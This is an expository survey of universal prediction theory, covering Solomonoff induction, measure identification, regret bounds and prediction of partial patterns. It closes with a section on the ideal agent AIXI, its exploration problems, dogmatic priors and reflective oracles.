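A mixture is still the better predictor for such a class. Since a program can list the class's members, mixing them with computable weights gives a computable measure. This mixture converges on every random sequence of each member, and its total error grows only linearly with the deficiency and the length of the programs involved. Milovanov's rule is more useful for the class of all computable measures, which no program can list.

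### Computing the rule, exactly or approximately

Milovanov notes that no program can compute the predictor, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Finding the best explanation requires K(Q), which a program can approach only from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs. The rule also has to ignore programs that produce probabilities for short strings but hang on longer ones. Recognizing these in general is harder than the halting problem, so the exact rule appears to require more computing power than M or W, whose forecasts are limit-computable.

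A predictor could also use a measure whose score is only close to the lowest. Li and colleagues show that the expected error remains finite if the score is always within a fixed number of bits, C, of the minimum and the coefficient c is at least 1, though their bound increases by a factor of 2^(C/c). Milovanov's proof for individual sequences also works with a fixed C when the coefficient is 3. The list of measures that could be chosen gets longer but stays finite, and measures for which the sequence is not random still end up with scores more than C bits above the minimum.

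The guarantee fails if the coefficient is below 1. A hypothesis can then memorize the data by assigning probability 1 to x and to some arbitrary continuation. Its score is within a constant of the minimum, because the rule adds less than one bit to the score for each bit of a hypothesis's program but a full bit for each bit of data that the hypothesis does not explain. If the source is a fair coin, a predictor that selects such hypotheses forecasts every flip with certainty and has infinite total error.

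An error proportional to the score is also too large, however small the coefficient. Suppose the predictor accepts any measure whose score is within one percent of the minimum. On long sequences of fair coin flips, a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time scores only about 0.7 percent higher than a fair coin. The predictor may therefore keep using the biased coin forever, so compressing the data to within one percent of the optimum does not guarantee that the forecasts converge.

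### Predicting a source without identifying it

A predictor's forecasts can converge even if it never identifies the source. For a coin whose bias is an unknown computable number, Laplace's rule, which forecasts from the share of 1s so far, converges to the bias on every random sequence, and a program can compute its forecasts. Identifying the coin is harder, because the learner must eventually settle on a program that computes the bias exactly. After a million flips, the data typically determine the bias only to about three decimal places, and infinitely many computable numbers agree with it that far.

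In a 2013 preprint, Vitányi and Nick Chater claimed that a program could nevertheless do this for every computable source. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues proved that this is impossible in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2017). They only require the learner to find some computable measure for which the sequence is random, since a single sequence may not determine the true source. For example, a second source could flip a coin once and, depending on the result, either print 0s forever or imitate the true source. Every sequence that is random for the true source is then also random for the second.

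Bienvenu and colleagues show that this is impossible even when the learner may keep changing its guess forever. The learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some step on, the sequence's randomness deficiency relative to each guess stays below a fixed limit. Every program that tries this has less than, say, a one percent chance of success on the flips of some coin with a computable bias.

Bienvenu and colleagues prove this by supposing that some program succeeds with probability at least δ on each of these coins. The program is *visibly wrong* after step N if the deficiency relative to one of its later guesses exceeds N. They choose N and an interval of biases so that, for every bias in the interval, this happens with probability at most q, where q is almost as low as any such choice allows. By repeatedly narrowing the interval, they find a computable bias b for which the program is visibly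 wrong after every N with probability close to q.

On the coin with bias b, the program also succeeds with probability at least δ. After some large number n of flips, it has made at most 2ⁿ different guesses on strings of that length. We then replace b with another computable bias b′, so close to b that the probabilities of the first n flips barely change. We choose b′ so that every guessed measure gives probability zero to the sequences whose share of 1s tends to b′. The guesses that were good for b are therefore all wrong for b′, and the deficiency relative to them is infinite. The program is visibly wrong for b′ with probability close to q + δ, although q was supposed to be the maximum on this interval.

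Vitányi and Chater's corrected paper, *Identification of Probabilities* (2017), shows that a program can identify a suitable measure from a smaller class if it can list the candidates, as it can for coins with rational biases. The program compares the deficiencies it has found so far, adding a penalty for measures later in the list. This comparison fails for the class of all computable measures because the list would have to include programs that may hang.

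### What a learner needs in order to identify the source

With a halting oracle, a learner can identify a suitable measure for every computable source. Bienvenu and colleagues score each candidate program by adding its complexity to the largest deficiency found on any initial part of the data. This score never decreases as more data arrive. Only finitely many programs are simple enough to score as low as the best complete measure, and those that hang are eventually eliminated, so the learner settles on one program. By Vovk's theorem, the forecasts of that program's measure converge to the true ones.

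Milovanov's rule usually settles on one measure too. When a sequence is random for two computable measures, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to its initial segments converges to a positive number, so the difference between their scores also converges. The rule therefore eventually stops switching, unless two measures tie in the limit.

An oracle weaker than a halting oracle can be enough. Barmpalias and Stephan (2017), in *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit*, prove that an oracle is sufficient exactly when it is *high*, meaning that it can compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function. A learner can use this function as a time limit, dismissing programs that take too long to produce their next probabilities. *Equivalences between learning of data and probability distributions, and their applications* (2018) shows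 that identifying the source still requires a high oracle even when the only possible sources are coins with computable biases.

Barmpalias and Stephan construct a learner that needs no oracle but achieves something weaker. On every random sequence of a computable source, it guesses one correct program infinitely often and each other program only finitely often. We can't tell from this at any stage whether the current guess is the correct one.

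Bienvenu and colleagues also found that a program can succeed if the deficiencies of its guesses need not stay below a fixed limit. From some step on, the sequence is then random for every measure the program outputs. The program combines the successive approximations to the oracle learner's choice into one measure that dominates the final choice. However, these guesses do not provide a universal way to predict. Forecasting each symbol with the latest guess would be a computable procedure, and by a variant of Putnam's argument, every such procedure fails on some computable sequence. Each measure the learner outputs would eventually forecast well if the learner kept it, but the learner may replace it before then.

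## What a universal predictor guarantees on every sequence

W and Milovanov's rule converge on every random sequence, but these results, like Solomonoff's theorem, assume that a computable source produces the data. M also has guarantees that assume no source. On any sequence, even one that an adversary chooses with full knowledge of M, M's total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. If a sequence follows a computable rule at some of its steps, a rescaled version of M learns the rule, however irregular the other steps are.

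### Bounded regret

The *log loss* of a forecast is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. A forecast of ½ costs one bit, and a forecast of 0.1 costs 3.3. Because forecasts multiply along a string, a predictor's total log loss on a string x is −log₂ of the probability it gives x. M's *regret* relative to another predictor ν is M's total loss minus ν's. If M dominates ν with weight w, then for every string x

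M(x) ≥ w·ν(x), and therefore
−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w).

The bound holds relative to every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, a class that includes every computable predictor. If a predictor with weight 2⁻¹⁰ gives each of a million observed bits a probability of 0.9, its total loss is about 152,003 bits, so M's is at most 152,013. An opponent who follows ν and bets against M at M's own odds can never multiply the starting capital by more than 1/w, where w is the weight of ν. In this example, that limit is 1,024.

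*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a specialized machine can still predict a particular sequence better than M. On 000…, M always incurs some loss, while a machine that only prints zeros incurs none. M can also do far better than another predictor. A fair-coin forecaster loses one bit per step on the same sequence, while M's total loss stays finite.

The bound does not imply convergence, because the regret is a sum of terms log₂(νₜ/Mₜ) that can be positive or negative. In Solomonoff's theorem, averaging over the source makes each term nonnegative. Without a source to average over, gains at some steps can offset errors at others.

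Sterkenburg points out that M's forecasts need not approach certainty in the correct bits, even when those of some predictor in its class do. The regret bound does not ensure that they do. Suppose ν gives the bit that occurs at step t a probability of t/(t + 1). These forecasts tend to 1, and their total loss after n steps is log₂(n + 1). Another predictor could give the correct bit a probability of ½ at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a probability of 1 at all other steps. Its regret relative to ν would never exceed one bit, but its forecasts would never converge.

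### What the errors on α cost

On the random sequence α, Hutter and Muchnik's predictor M′ gives the next bit a probability of at least 2/3 at about a quarter of all steps, while the fair coin measure always gives it ½. Yet the total log loss of M′ is almost the same as that of the fair coin measure.

The fair coin loses exactly n bits on the first n bits of α. M′ loses at least as much, because it never gives an initial part of α a probability above 2⁻ⁿ. Dominance also bounds the loss from above. If M gives the fair coin a weight of 2⁻⁵, then M′, which contains M with weight 1/9, gives the coin a weight of at least 2⁻⁵/9, so after a million bits M′ has lost between 1,000,000 and 1,000,008.2 bits. If these forecasts are used to compress α, the failure to converge adds at most about one byte, however long the file is.

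M′ must therefore do worse than the coin at other steps. Giving probability 2/3 to the bit that occurs reduces the loss by log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits compared with the coin. M′ saves at least this much on each of 250,000 of the first million steps, or at least about 104,000 bits in total. Since it cannot beat the coin overall, it loses at least 0.138 bits more than the coin per step, on average, over the other 750,000 steps. At those steps, the geometric mean of its probabilities for the bits that occur is at most 0.454.

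Most of these gains and losses come from ν, the hypothesis about sequences to the left of α to which Hutter and Muchnik give most of the weight in M′. Relative to the coin, ν gains one bit at every 0 and loses one bit on average at each 1. When a 1 is followed by ten 0s, ν loses nine or ten bits at the 1 and then gains ten bits over the 0s. These fluctuations continue forever, but the losses do not accumulate.

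### Squared errors and yes-or-no decisions

Other ways of scoring forecasts can give different results. One alternative is a loss of (1 − p)² when the bit that occurs had probability p. The fair coin's loss is then ¼ at every step. On α, ν has no loss at the 0s and a loss of 1/(1 + β)² at each 1, where β is the number whose binary digits are the remaining bits of α. Because α is random, the values of β spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the loss at the 1s averages ½. Half the bits are 1s, so ν's overall average loss is ¼, the same as the coin's. The average loss of M′ is as close to ¼ as we like if M has a small enough weight in M′.

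The equality is particular to this example. Dominance does not keep the total squared error within a constant of a rival's, as shown by Hutter's equal mixture of a ¼ coin and a ¾ coin, whose forecasts on 0101… never settle. The mixture's log-loss regret relative to the ¼ coin never exceeds 0.585 bits, but its squared error averages 0.3203, compared with 0.3125 for that coin. After a million steps, its total is about 7,800 higher. Multiplying each hypothesis's weight by e^(−s/2) after a squared error of s avoids this problem and keeps the regret in squared error to at most 2 ln(1/w), but the resulting predictor is no longer the Bayesian mixture. Hutter's mixture also does not determine whether M itself can fall steadily behind a rival in squared error.

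For yes-or-no decisions, the guarantee fails for every M. Suppose someone always guesses the bit to which M assigns the higher probability. Putnam's diagonal construction, applied to M, gives a sequence that always continues with the other bit, so every guess is wrong. The sequence is random for a fair coin, so someone who always guesses 0 is right half the time.

The probabilities M gives to the bits of this sequence nevertheless approach ½ from below, and M's log loss and squared error both stay within a constant of the coin's. The guesses fail because each depends only on which side of ½ the forecast lies, however small the difference. Every rule for making definite guesses fails this way on some sequence, since we can choose each bit to be the opposite of the rule's guess. Hutter's bound on losses from decisions avoids the problem by averaging over the source, under which such a sequence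 has probability zero.

### Learning a pattern in part of a sequence

Often only some of the symbols are worth predicting. In online classification, a program sees an image, guesses its label, learns the correct label and moves on to the next image. Images and labels then alternate in one long sequence. There may be a simple rule that determines the label from the image, but no reason to think that a computable source produces the images. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, study this problem through sequences such as

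11 00 00 11 00 11 11 …,

where each even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary.

If each even bit repeats the odd bit before it and the odd bits are fair coin flips, the whole sequence has a computable source, and M learns the repetition with probability one. If the odd bits are arbitrary, Solomonoff's theorem does not apply, and the regret bound does not guarantee that M learns the repetition, because it limits only the total loss. A predictor that uses the repetition loses one bit per pair, and M loses at most a constant more in total. But M could do better than that predictor on the odd bits and lose the gain on the even bits.

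The result depends on whether we rescale M's forecasts to sum to 1, as Solomonoff did. This *normalization* gives the forecasts

M̂(b|x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

If M(x) = 0.10, M(x0) = 0.06 and M(x1) = 0.02, then after x, M's forecasts for 0 and 1 are 0.6 and 0.2, while those of its normalization M̂ are 0.75 and 0.25. Both sets of forecasts are limit-computable, so normalization does not make prediction harder.

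Lattimore and colleagues prove that M̂ learns every computable pattern in a sequence, even one that determines only some of the bits. Let f be a program that halts on every string and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence ω and is always right, the probabilities that M̂ gives to those bits tend to 1.

### Why the normalized predictor succeeds

The proof compares M with a second universal function, m. M(y) is the probability that a machine's output begins with y, while m(y) is the probability that a machine prints exactly y and halts. m(y) equals 2^(−K(y)) up to a constant factor, where K(y) is the length of the shortest program that prints y. The values of m over all strings sum to at most 1, and m dominates every other lower semicomputable function with this property.

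None of the strings that end with f's first mistake extends another, so M's values on them add up to at most 1. Because f always halts, a program can recognize these strings. The function that equals M on them and zero elsewhere is therefore lower semicomputable, and m dominates it. M(y) is usually much larger than m(y), but when y is one of these strings, M(y) is at most a constant times m(y).

At a step n where f names the next bit, the string y that breaks the pattern is ω₁…ωₙ with its last bit flipped. Flipping one bit changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, so m(y) is at most a constant times m(ω₁…ωₙ). The probability that M̂ gives to the wrong bit is then at most

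constant · m(ω₁…ωₙ) / M(ω₁…ωₙ).

The ratio m/M tends to zero along every infinite sequence. For example, after n zeros of the sequence 000…, M is still above a fixed positive number, while m is about 2^(−K(n)). For the general case, Lattimore and colleagues relied on a private communication from Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public version of that proof, but their results in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) imply the stronger statement that the sum of the ratios along the sequence, each raised to any fixed power above 1, is finite.

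The theorem also covers rules that never halt on some strings, as long as they halt on every initial part of ω. For example, if ω lists programs that produce output, each followed by the first bit of its output, M̂ learns to predict those bits. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails if the rule f may run forever on some initial parts of ω instead of abstaining.

### Why the unnormalized predictor can fail

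M assigns the wrong bit no more probability than M̂ does, so this probability tends to zero for M as well. But M's probability for the correct bit need not tend to 1, because M may leave some probability unassigned to either bit. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits on which this happens infinitely often.

The first step is to find strings z for which M(z0) and M(z1) are both tiny compared with M(z). Fix a number n and start with the empty string z. Whenever the rising lower bound on M(z0) or M(z1) exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, append the other bit to z. Each extension leaves behind more than 2⁻ⁿ of M's probability, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ extensions. When they stop, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2⁻ⁿ.

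M(z) itself is much larger. A program with n built in can print the bits of z as it finds them, then keep searching forever without printing another bit. Since n has a short description, M(z) is at least a constant times 1/n². The probabilities M gives to 0 and 1 after z therefore add up to at most a constant times n²·2^(1−n). For n = 30, ignoring the constant, this is less than two millionths. Almost all of M(z) comes from programs that print z and then nothing more.

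Joining such strings for larger and larger n gives an infinite sequence on which the sum of the forecasts repeatedly comes close to zero. Each new n must be large enough to outweigh the influence of the earlier strings. The last step is to write every bit twice. One can convert any program that stalls after a bit of the original sequence into one that stalls between the two copies of that bit. The converted programs keep at least a fixed share of the probability, so M's forecast for the second copy falls below a constant less than 1 infinitely often.

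This failure affects decisions less than probabilities. Lattimore and colleagues note that M's probability for the correct bit stays above a positive constant. Since its probability for the wrong bit tends to zero, someone who chooses the more probable bit eventually stops making mistakes on the even bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also think the failure affects only some universal semimeasures. Normalization always removes this failure, but it does not always remove the failure on random sequences.

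### How fast the pattern emerges

On a fully computable sequence with a k-bit program, M's total error is at most about 0.69k. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no similar bound holds for patterns in only part of a sequence, which answers a question from Lattimore and colleagues. When each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, the total error of M̂ on the even-numbered bits can still be infinite. This error grows slowly, reaching at least the order of log N/log log N for infinitely many lengths N.

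The total squared error is always finite, but the proven bound on it is of order k⁴·4ᵏ for a pattern with a k-bit program. The proof leaves open whether a polynomial bound is possible in general. For classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit, the proven bound is of order k³·log⁴k.

These bounds come from a game between two players. Alice reveals step by step how much probability M gives to breaking the pattern at each point, up to a total of 1. Bob distributes one unit of probability over the sequences that keep the pattern, and may add probability but never withdraw it. At each point we divide Alice's amount by Bob's. Bob wins if the sum of the squared ratios stays below a fixed limit along every sequence. If a program can play a winning strategy for Bob, his probabilities form a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M dominates this semimeasure with a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, which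 is why the bound is exponential.

Without the squares, Bob can lose because he cannot withdraw probability. Suppose the limit is 1 and Alice begins by putting ¼ on each of the strings 0 and 00. Bob must then give 0 at least ½. If he gives it more, Alice puts ½ on the string 1, where Bob has less than ½ left, and the ratio exceeds 1. If he gives it exactly ½, he must give all of that to 00. Alice then puts ½ on 01, where Bob can never have more than ½ because he cannot take back what he gave 00, and the sum along 01 reaches at least 5/4. Bauwens and Kuznetsov adapt a strategy by Mikhail Andreev and Akim Kumok that lets Alice push the sum past any limit.

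On some sequences whose even bits are all 0, the probability M̂ assigns to the next even bit being 0 approaches 1, but the product of these probabilities over all future even bits is zero because the total error is infinite. This is like being nearly certain each day that the sun will rise tomorrow, but also certain that one day it will not. Such sequences have probability zero under every computable source. A version of M that takes the odd bits as given inputs instead of predicting them avoids the problem entirely, because its total error on the even bits is always finite.

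These results cover only rules that determine a bit with certainty. Lattimore and colleagues leave open what happens when the rule gives only a probability. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* asks, for a simple case, whether M's forecasts for the odd bits still tend to ½ when those bits are fair coin flips and an adversary chooses each even bit in an incomputable way after seeing all earlier bits.

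### Whether M is optimal

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes reliable universal predictors from optimal ones. A *reliable* predictor does nearly as well as if it knew the true source, whatever that source is, while an *optimal* one does nearly as well as any other predictor, whatever the data are. Solomonoff's theorem concerns reliability and requires the source to be computable. The regret bound seems to provide optimality under the weaker assumption that the competing predictors are computable, which is plausibly true of the predictors people can use even if nature is not computable. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. Reichenbach argued that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but perhaps one can show that it succeeds if any method does.

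Sterkenburg nevertheless denies that M is optimal in this sense. If the possible methods are the computable predictors, M is not one of them. M's forecasts are only limit-computable, so the natural larger class that includes M would be all limit-computable predictors. But Putnam's diagonal argument, with a halting oracle added, produces a limit-computable predictor that M cannot match. The same problem recurs at every higher level of computability. M is optimal only among the predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures, and Sterkenburg sees no independent reason to regard these as the possible methods.

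Putnam required a predictor to detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself. Sterkenburg (2017) grants that M meets versions of both requirements, but only under a weakened notion of computability. He argues that although this could be called the best available compromise, one could equally say that M fails both requirements, and that if they really are requirements, no universal prediction method exists.

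The defender could also give up optimality and value M only for its reliability. Sterkenburg then asks why not use a mixture of all computable measures, which is just as reliable and loses no probability. The theorem on partial patterns suggests a reason to prefer M̂, because its proof relies on M being lower semicomputable and so does not carry over to that mixture. This reason does not apply to M without normalization, which can fail on repeated bits.

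A separate objection is that the constant log₂(1/w) depends on the choice of universal machine. For any finite set of data, we can choose a machine that assigns a particular rival as little weight as we like, which makes the bound useless for those data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) respond in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* by making M relative to what the forecaster already knows. Let q be all the information available, such as a snapshot of the internet, and let M_q be the universal predictor whose programs can read q. If the forecaster has a better programming language or a trained model, q includes it, and short programs can then use it.

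They prove that a rival with code p can beat M_q on data x by at most

log₂(M_pq(x)/M_q(x)) + constant,

where the programs of M_pq can read both p and q. The proof is short, because M_pq has access to the rival's code and therefore dominates the rival. The logarithm measures how much information the code contains about the data beyond what is in q. This can be a much better bound than the length of the code. A rival that carries an endless list of random bits unrelated to the data has infinitely long code but hardly any advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information, so a forecaster cannot invent a rival that does much better.

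This is a good answer to the objection about the choice of machine, although the constant still depends on a reference computer. M_q is still not a method that anyone can use, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They present it as the optimum in the limit of unlimited computation, and such an ideal need not belong to the class of methods we compare it with. Sterkenburg's remaining complaint is that the ideal does not help us choose a computable approximation. Guidance on that choice would have to come from the trade-off between computing time and the amount of data, which Ebtekar and colleagues set aside.

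Their optimum also concerns only log loss. On α, M′ satisfies the regret bound just as a convergent predictor does, so optimality in this sense does not distinguish forecasts that settle down from forecasts that fluctuate forever.

One can also keep the predictor computable and compare it with fewer methods. Arnold and Sterkenburg had objected to a related program, *meta-induction*, which combines the forecasts of other methods according to their past success, because its optimality theorem covered only finitely many methods. *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) extends the theorem to a growing pool, as long as the number of methods grows less than exponentially with time. This limit is natural under log loss, where equal weights give a regret bound equal to the logarithm of the number of methods. With less than exponential growth, the bound per step becomes negligible.

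## What the results mean for universal agents such as AIXI

The predictor discussed so far does not influence the sequence it observes. In 2000 Hutter combined Solomonoff's theory with decision theory to define AIXI, an ideal agent whose actions affect the data it receives. In a computable environment, AIXI's forecasts for the actions it takes converge with probability one, and failures to converge on individual random sequences do not reduce its expected reward. A more serious problem is that AIXI may never try the best actions. Individual failures can matter when the environment is incomputable, for example because it contains another universal agent.

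### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ and receives a *percept* eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) of receiving certain percepts if the agent takes certain actions. Percepts may depend on all earlier actions but not on later ones. AIXI mixes all lower semicomputable environments, just as M mixes semimeasures:

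ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. Its *value* in an environment is the expected sum of its future rewards, discounted so that later rewards count less and scaled so that the sum lies between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each reward counts 90 percent as much as one a step earlier. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the policy with the highest value in ξ. AIXI chooses an action by considering every percept that might follow, the best action after each percept, and so on, and weighting the resulting rewards by their probabilities under ξ.

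AIXI is therefore optimal on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted as AIXI weights them, but that in some of them another agent gets a higher reward.

### Learning about the actions it takes

Suppose the true environment μ is computable. The inequality ξ ≥ w(μ)·μ holds for every sequence of actions, so the proof of Solomonoff's theorem works for any policy, even an incomputable one. With probability one, ξ's forecasts for the next percept, given the agent's action, converge to those of μ.

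The value of a policy depends on the whole future, so convergence of the next forecast is not always enough to make the agent's value estimates converge. Hutter proved in 2005 that the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value in the mean. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), strengthens this to convergence with probability one. Dominance implies, by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, that ξ and μ eventually give nearly the same probability to every future event, however distant. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the estimated and true values differ by at most the largest difference between these probabilities.

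This is *on-policy* convergence, because it concerns only the policy the agent follows. *Exploration Potential* (2016) points out that the agent might not learn the value of any other policy, including the best one.

For example, suppose an agent has two levers. The left lever always pays 0.5. The right lever always pays 1, but the agent gives this only a 5 percent probability and otherwise expects it to pay 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the right lever has a value of 1 if it pays, and 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45 if it does not and the agent goes back to the left one. The average is

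0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.45 = 0.4775,

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore pulls the left lever. Both hypotheses predict the same payment from it, so the 5 percent never changes and the agent never tries the right lever. Its estimate for the left lever is exactly right from the start, while its estimate for the right lever remains at 0.4775 although the true value is 1.

The source could have produced the off-sequence symbols, and the bound on the average error includes them, but no such average covers an action that the agent never takes.

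### Priors that prevent exploration

In the example, the agent's prior was merely unlucky. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a universal prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Choose a computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation. Then define a new mixture

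ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

ξ′ is still universal because it contains ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probabilities, so no evidence can distinguish them and the weight of ν remains 1/(1 + ε). A deviation from π is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε). If π itself promises more than ε, the agent keeps following it. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.

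With ε = 0.01, the agent believes with 99 percent probability that any deviation from π ruins its future, and it keeps following π unless π's expected value is one percent or less. If π always pulls the left lever, the agent never tries the right one, even if the original ξ assigned a probability close to 1 to the right lever giving more reward. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each correct prediction, but π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so the agent does worse than one that guesses at random. The belief that deviating ruins the future affects only agents that value future rewards, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward does succeed at prediction.

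The same change of prior does little harm to a predictor. Going from ξ to ξ′ reduces each environment's weight by at most a factor of 200, which adds at most ln 200 ≈ 5.3 to the bound on the expected Hellinger sum in Solomonoff's theorem. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecasts, so the data eventually correct its prior, but an agent that always follows π never receives the data that would refute ν.

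Leike and Hutter also construct a prior for agents with a limited lifetime that makes all policies equally good. Its universal machine requires every program to begin with a string of arbitrary bits, one for each step of the agent's life, and uses these bits to scramble the actions. Averaged over all such strings, the percepts do not depend on the agent's actions. Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind both priors unnatural, but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the new machine can simulate the old one with few extra bits does not exclude dogmatic priors, since for ε = 0.01 the simulation takes only seven.

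These results undermine the existing claims that AIXI is optimal. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy is its value in a universal mixture, and AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own mixture. But with a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different mixture. Every policy, including AIXI, is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. This is because for any two policies, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second where they first differ. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a universal machine. In 2009 Hutter had already described the main problem for AIXI as finding a notion of optimality that is strong enough to be convincing but that some agent can satisfy.

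A better prior would not remove the problem entirely. *AIXIjs* (2017) reports Laurent Orseau's proof that if a mixture includes all computable environments, no policy that is optimal for the mixture approaches the best possible value in every one of them. The agent eventually stops exploring because it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy. An agent using this method picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. In the lever example, it would eventually pull the right one. But extra exploration can lead an agent into traps. Leike and Hutter mention another exploring agent, BayesExp, that must sometimes take actions it expects to greatly reduce its reward.

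### Bad sequences in computable environments

The sequences on which M fails have probability zero under every computable source. An incomputable policy makes the distribution of the whole history incomputable, but the exceptional histories still have probability zero because dominance holds for every sequence of actions. Since rewards are bounded, these histories contribute nothing to expected reward. Leike and Hutter do not discuss bad sequences, but this conclusion follows from Solomonoff's theorem and the definition of an expected value. In contrast, the agent that leaves the lever unexplored is certain to lose half of the possible reward.

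Even the artificial predictor M′, which Hutter and Muchnik built to fail on α, works well for an agent on average. Suppose the agent uses M′ to forecast a fair coin and can buy tickets that cost 0.6 and pay 1 if the next flip is a 0. It buys one whenever its forecast for a 0 exceeds 0.6, and each purchase loses 0.1 on average. If M′ gives the coin a weight of 2⁻⁵/9, the expected Hellinger sum is at most 5.66, and each purchase adds at least 0.01 to the sum. On average, the agent therefore buys at most 566 tickets and loses at most 57 units over an infinite lifetime. This loss comes from learning about the coin, and the possibility that the flips follow α adds nothing to it.

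In a deterministic computable environment, there is no exceptional set for the percepts the agent observes. Whatever actions it takes, ξ gives the resulting percepts a probability of at least w(μ), so the bound for computable sequences applies. But this bound does not make the agent explore. The levers form a deterministic environment, and the agent predicts every payment correctly but still misses the better lever.

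### Environments that no program can compute

Solomonoff's theorem does not apply if the environment is incomputable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* argues that this case may never arise in practice, since current physical theories are computable and a system of limited size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. But AIXI is incomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI may not be in the class of environments the first one considers.

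A device with a halting oracle could also show the agent the sequence α. The forecasts of M′ then fail to converge, but the agent who buys tickets loses almost nothing. Most of the weight in M′ belongs to ν, the hypothesis about sequences to the left of α. An agent using ν alone would buy a ticket before every 0, gaining 0.4 each time. Before a 1, ν's forecast for a 0 is 1/(1 + β), where β is the number whose binary digits are the bits after that 1. This exceeds 0.6 when β is below ⅔, which is the case at two thirds of the 1s. The average gain per step is

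½ · 0.4 − ½ · ⅔ · 0.6 = 0.

Someone who treats α as fair coin flips and never buys a ticket does equally well. The same calculation gives zero for any price between ½ and 1, and giving M a small enough weight in M′ brings the agent's average with M′ as close to zero as we like. This result is specific to the example and does not imply that failures to converge are always harmless.

An agent can also lose every round of a game while its forecasts converge. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and the first player wins if the choices match. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) refers to a proof that policies arbitrarily close to AIXI in value are limit-computable. If such an agent is deterministic, an opponent with a halting oracle could therefore calculate its choices and pick the other side every time. The agent would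 lose every round, whereas it would win half of them on average by tossing a coin.

The agent's forecasts would nevertheless become almost perfect. Each environment in ξ takes the agent's action as an input, so the mixture includes a very simple environment in which the opponent always shows the opposite side. The agent would learn to expect exactly this and conclude that both choices are worthless. Because a coin toss also loses in this simple environment, the agent could discover the advantage of tossing a coin only by trying it. This follows from the definition of ξ and shows that convergence is not enough for good play.

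### Reflective oracles

When two universal agents play each other, neither can simply simulate the other. The first would have to simulate the second simulating the first, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes produces an infinite loop. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described a way around this for Bayesian players. If each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict one another and approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

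It is hard to find a large class of strategies in which this condition holds for players who choose optimally. The class of computable strategies does not work, because a mixture of all of them is not computable, and the best response to that mixture is generally not computable either. Players who used this mixture as their belief would therefore play strategies to which their opponents assign zero probability.

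Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the device that solves this problem in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A *reflective oracle* answers questions about whether a program prints a certain symbol with probability above p, where the program may itself consult the oracle. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will print a 1 with probability above ½, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, so it answers yes with probability ½. The program then prints a 1 with probability exactly ½, which meets the condition for answering at random.

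The oracle also deals with programs that hang. Suppose a program prints 0 with probability 0.6, prints 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer as if the two probabilities summed to 1, without reducing either of them, for instance as if they were 0.7 and 0.3. A program can determine these completed probabilities to any precision by asking the oracle enough questions. Completing every program in this way produces a class of proper measures that a program can list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) builds a mixture that dominates such a class of environments.

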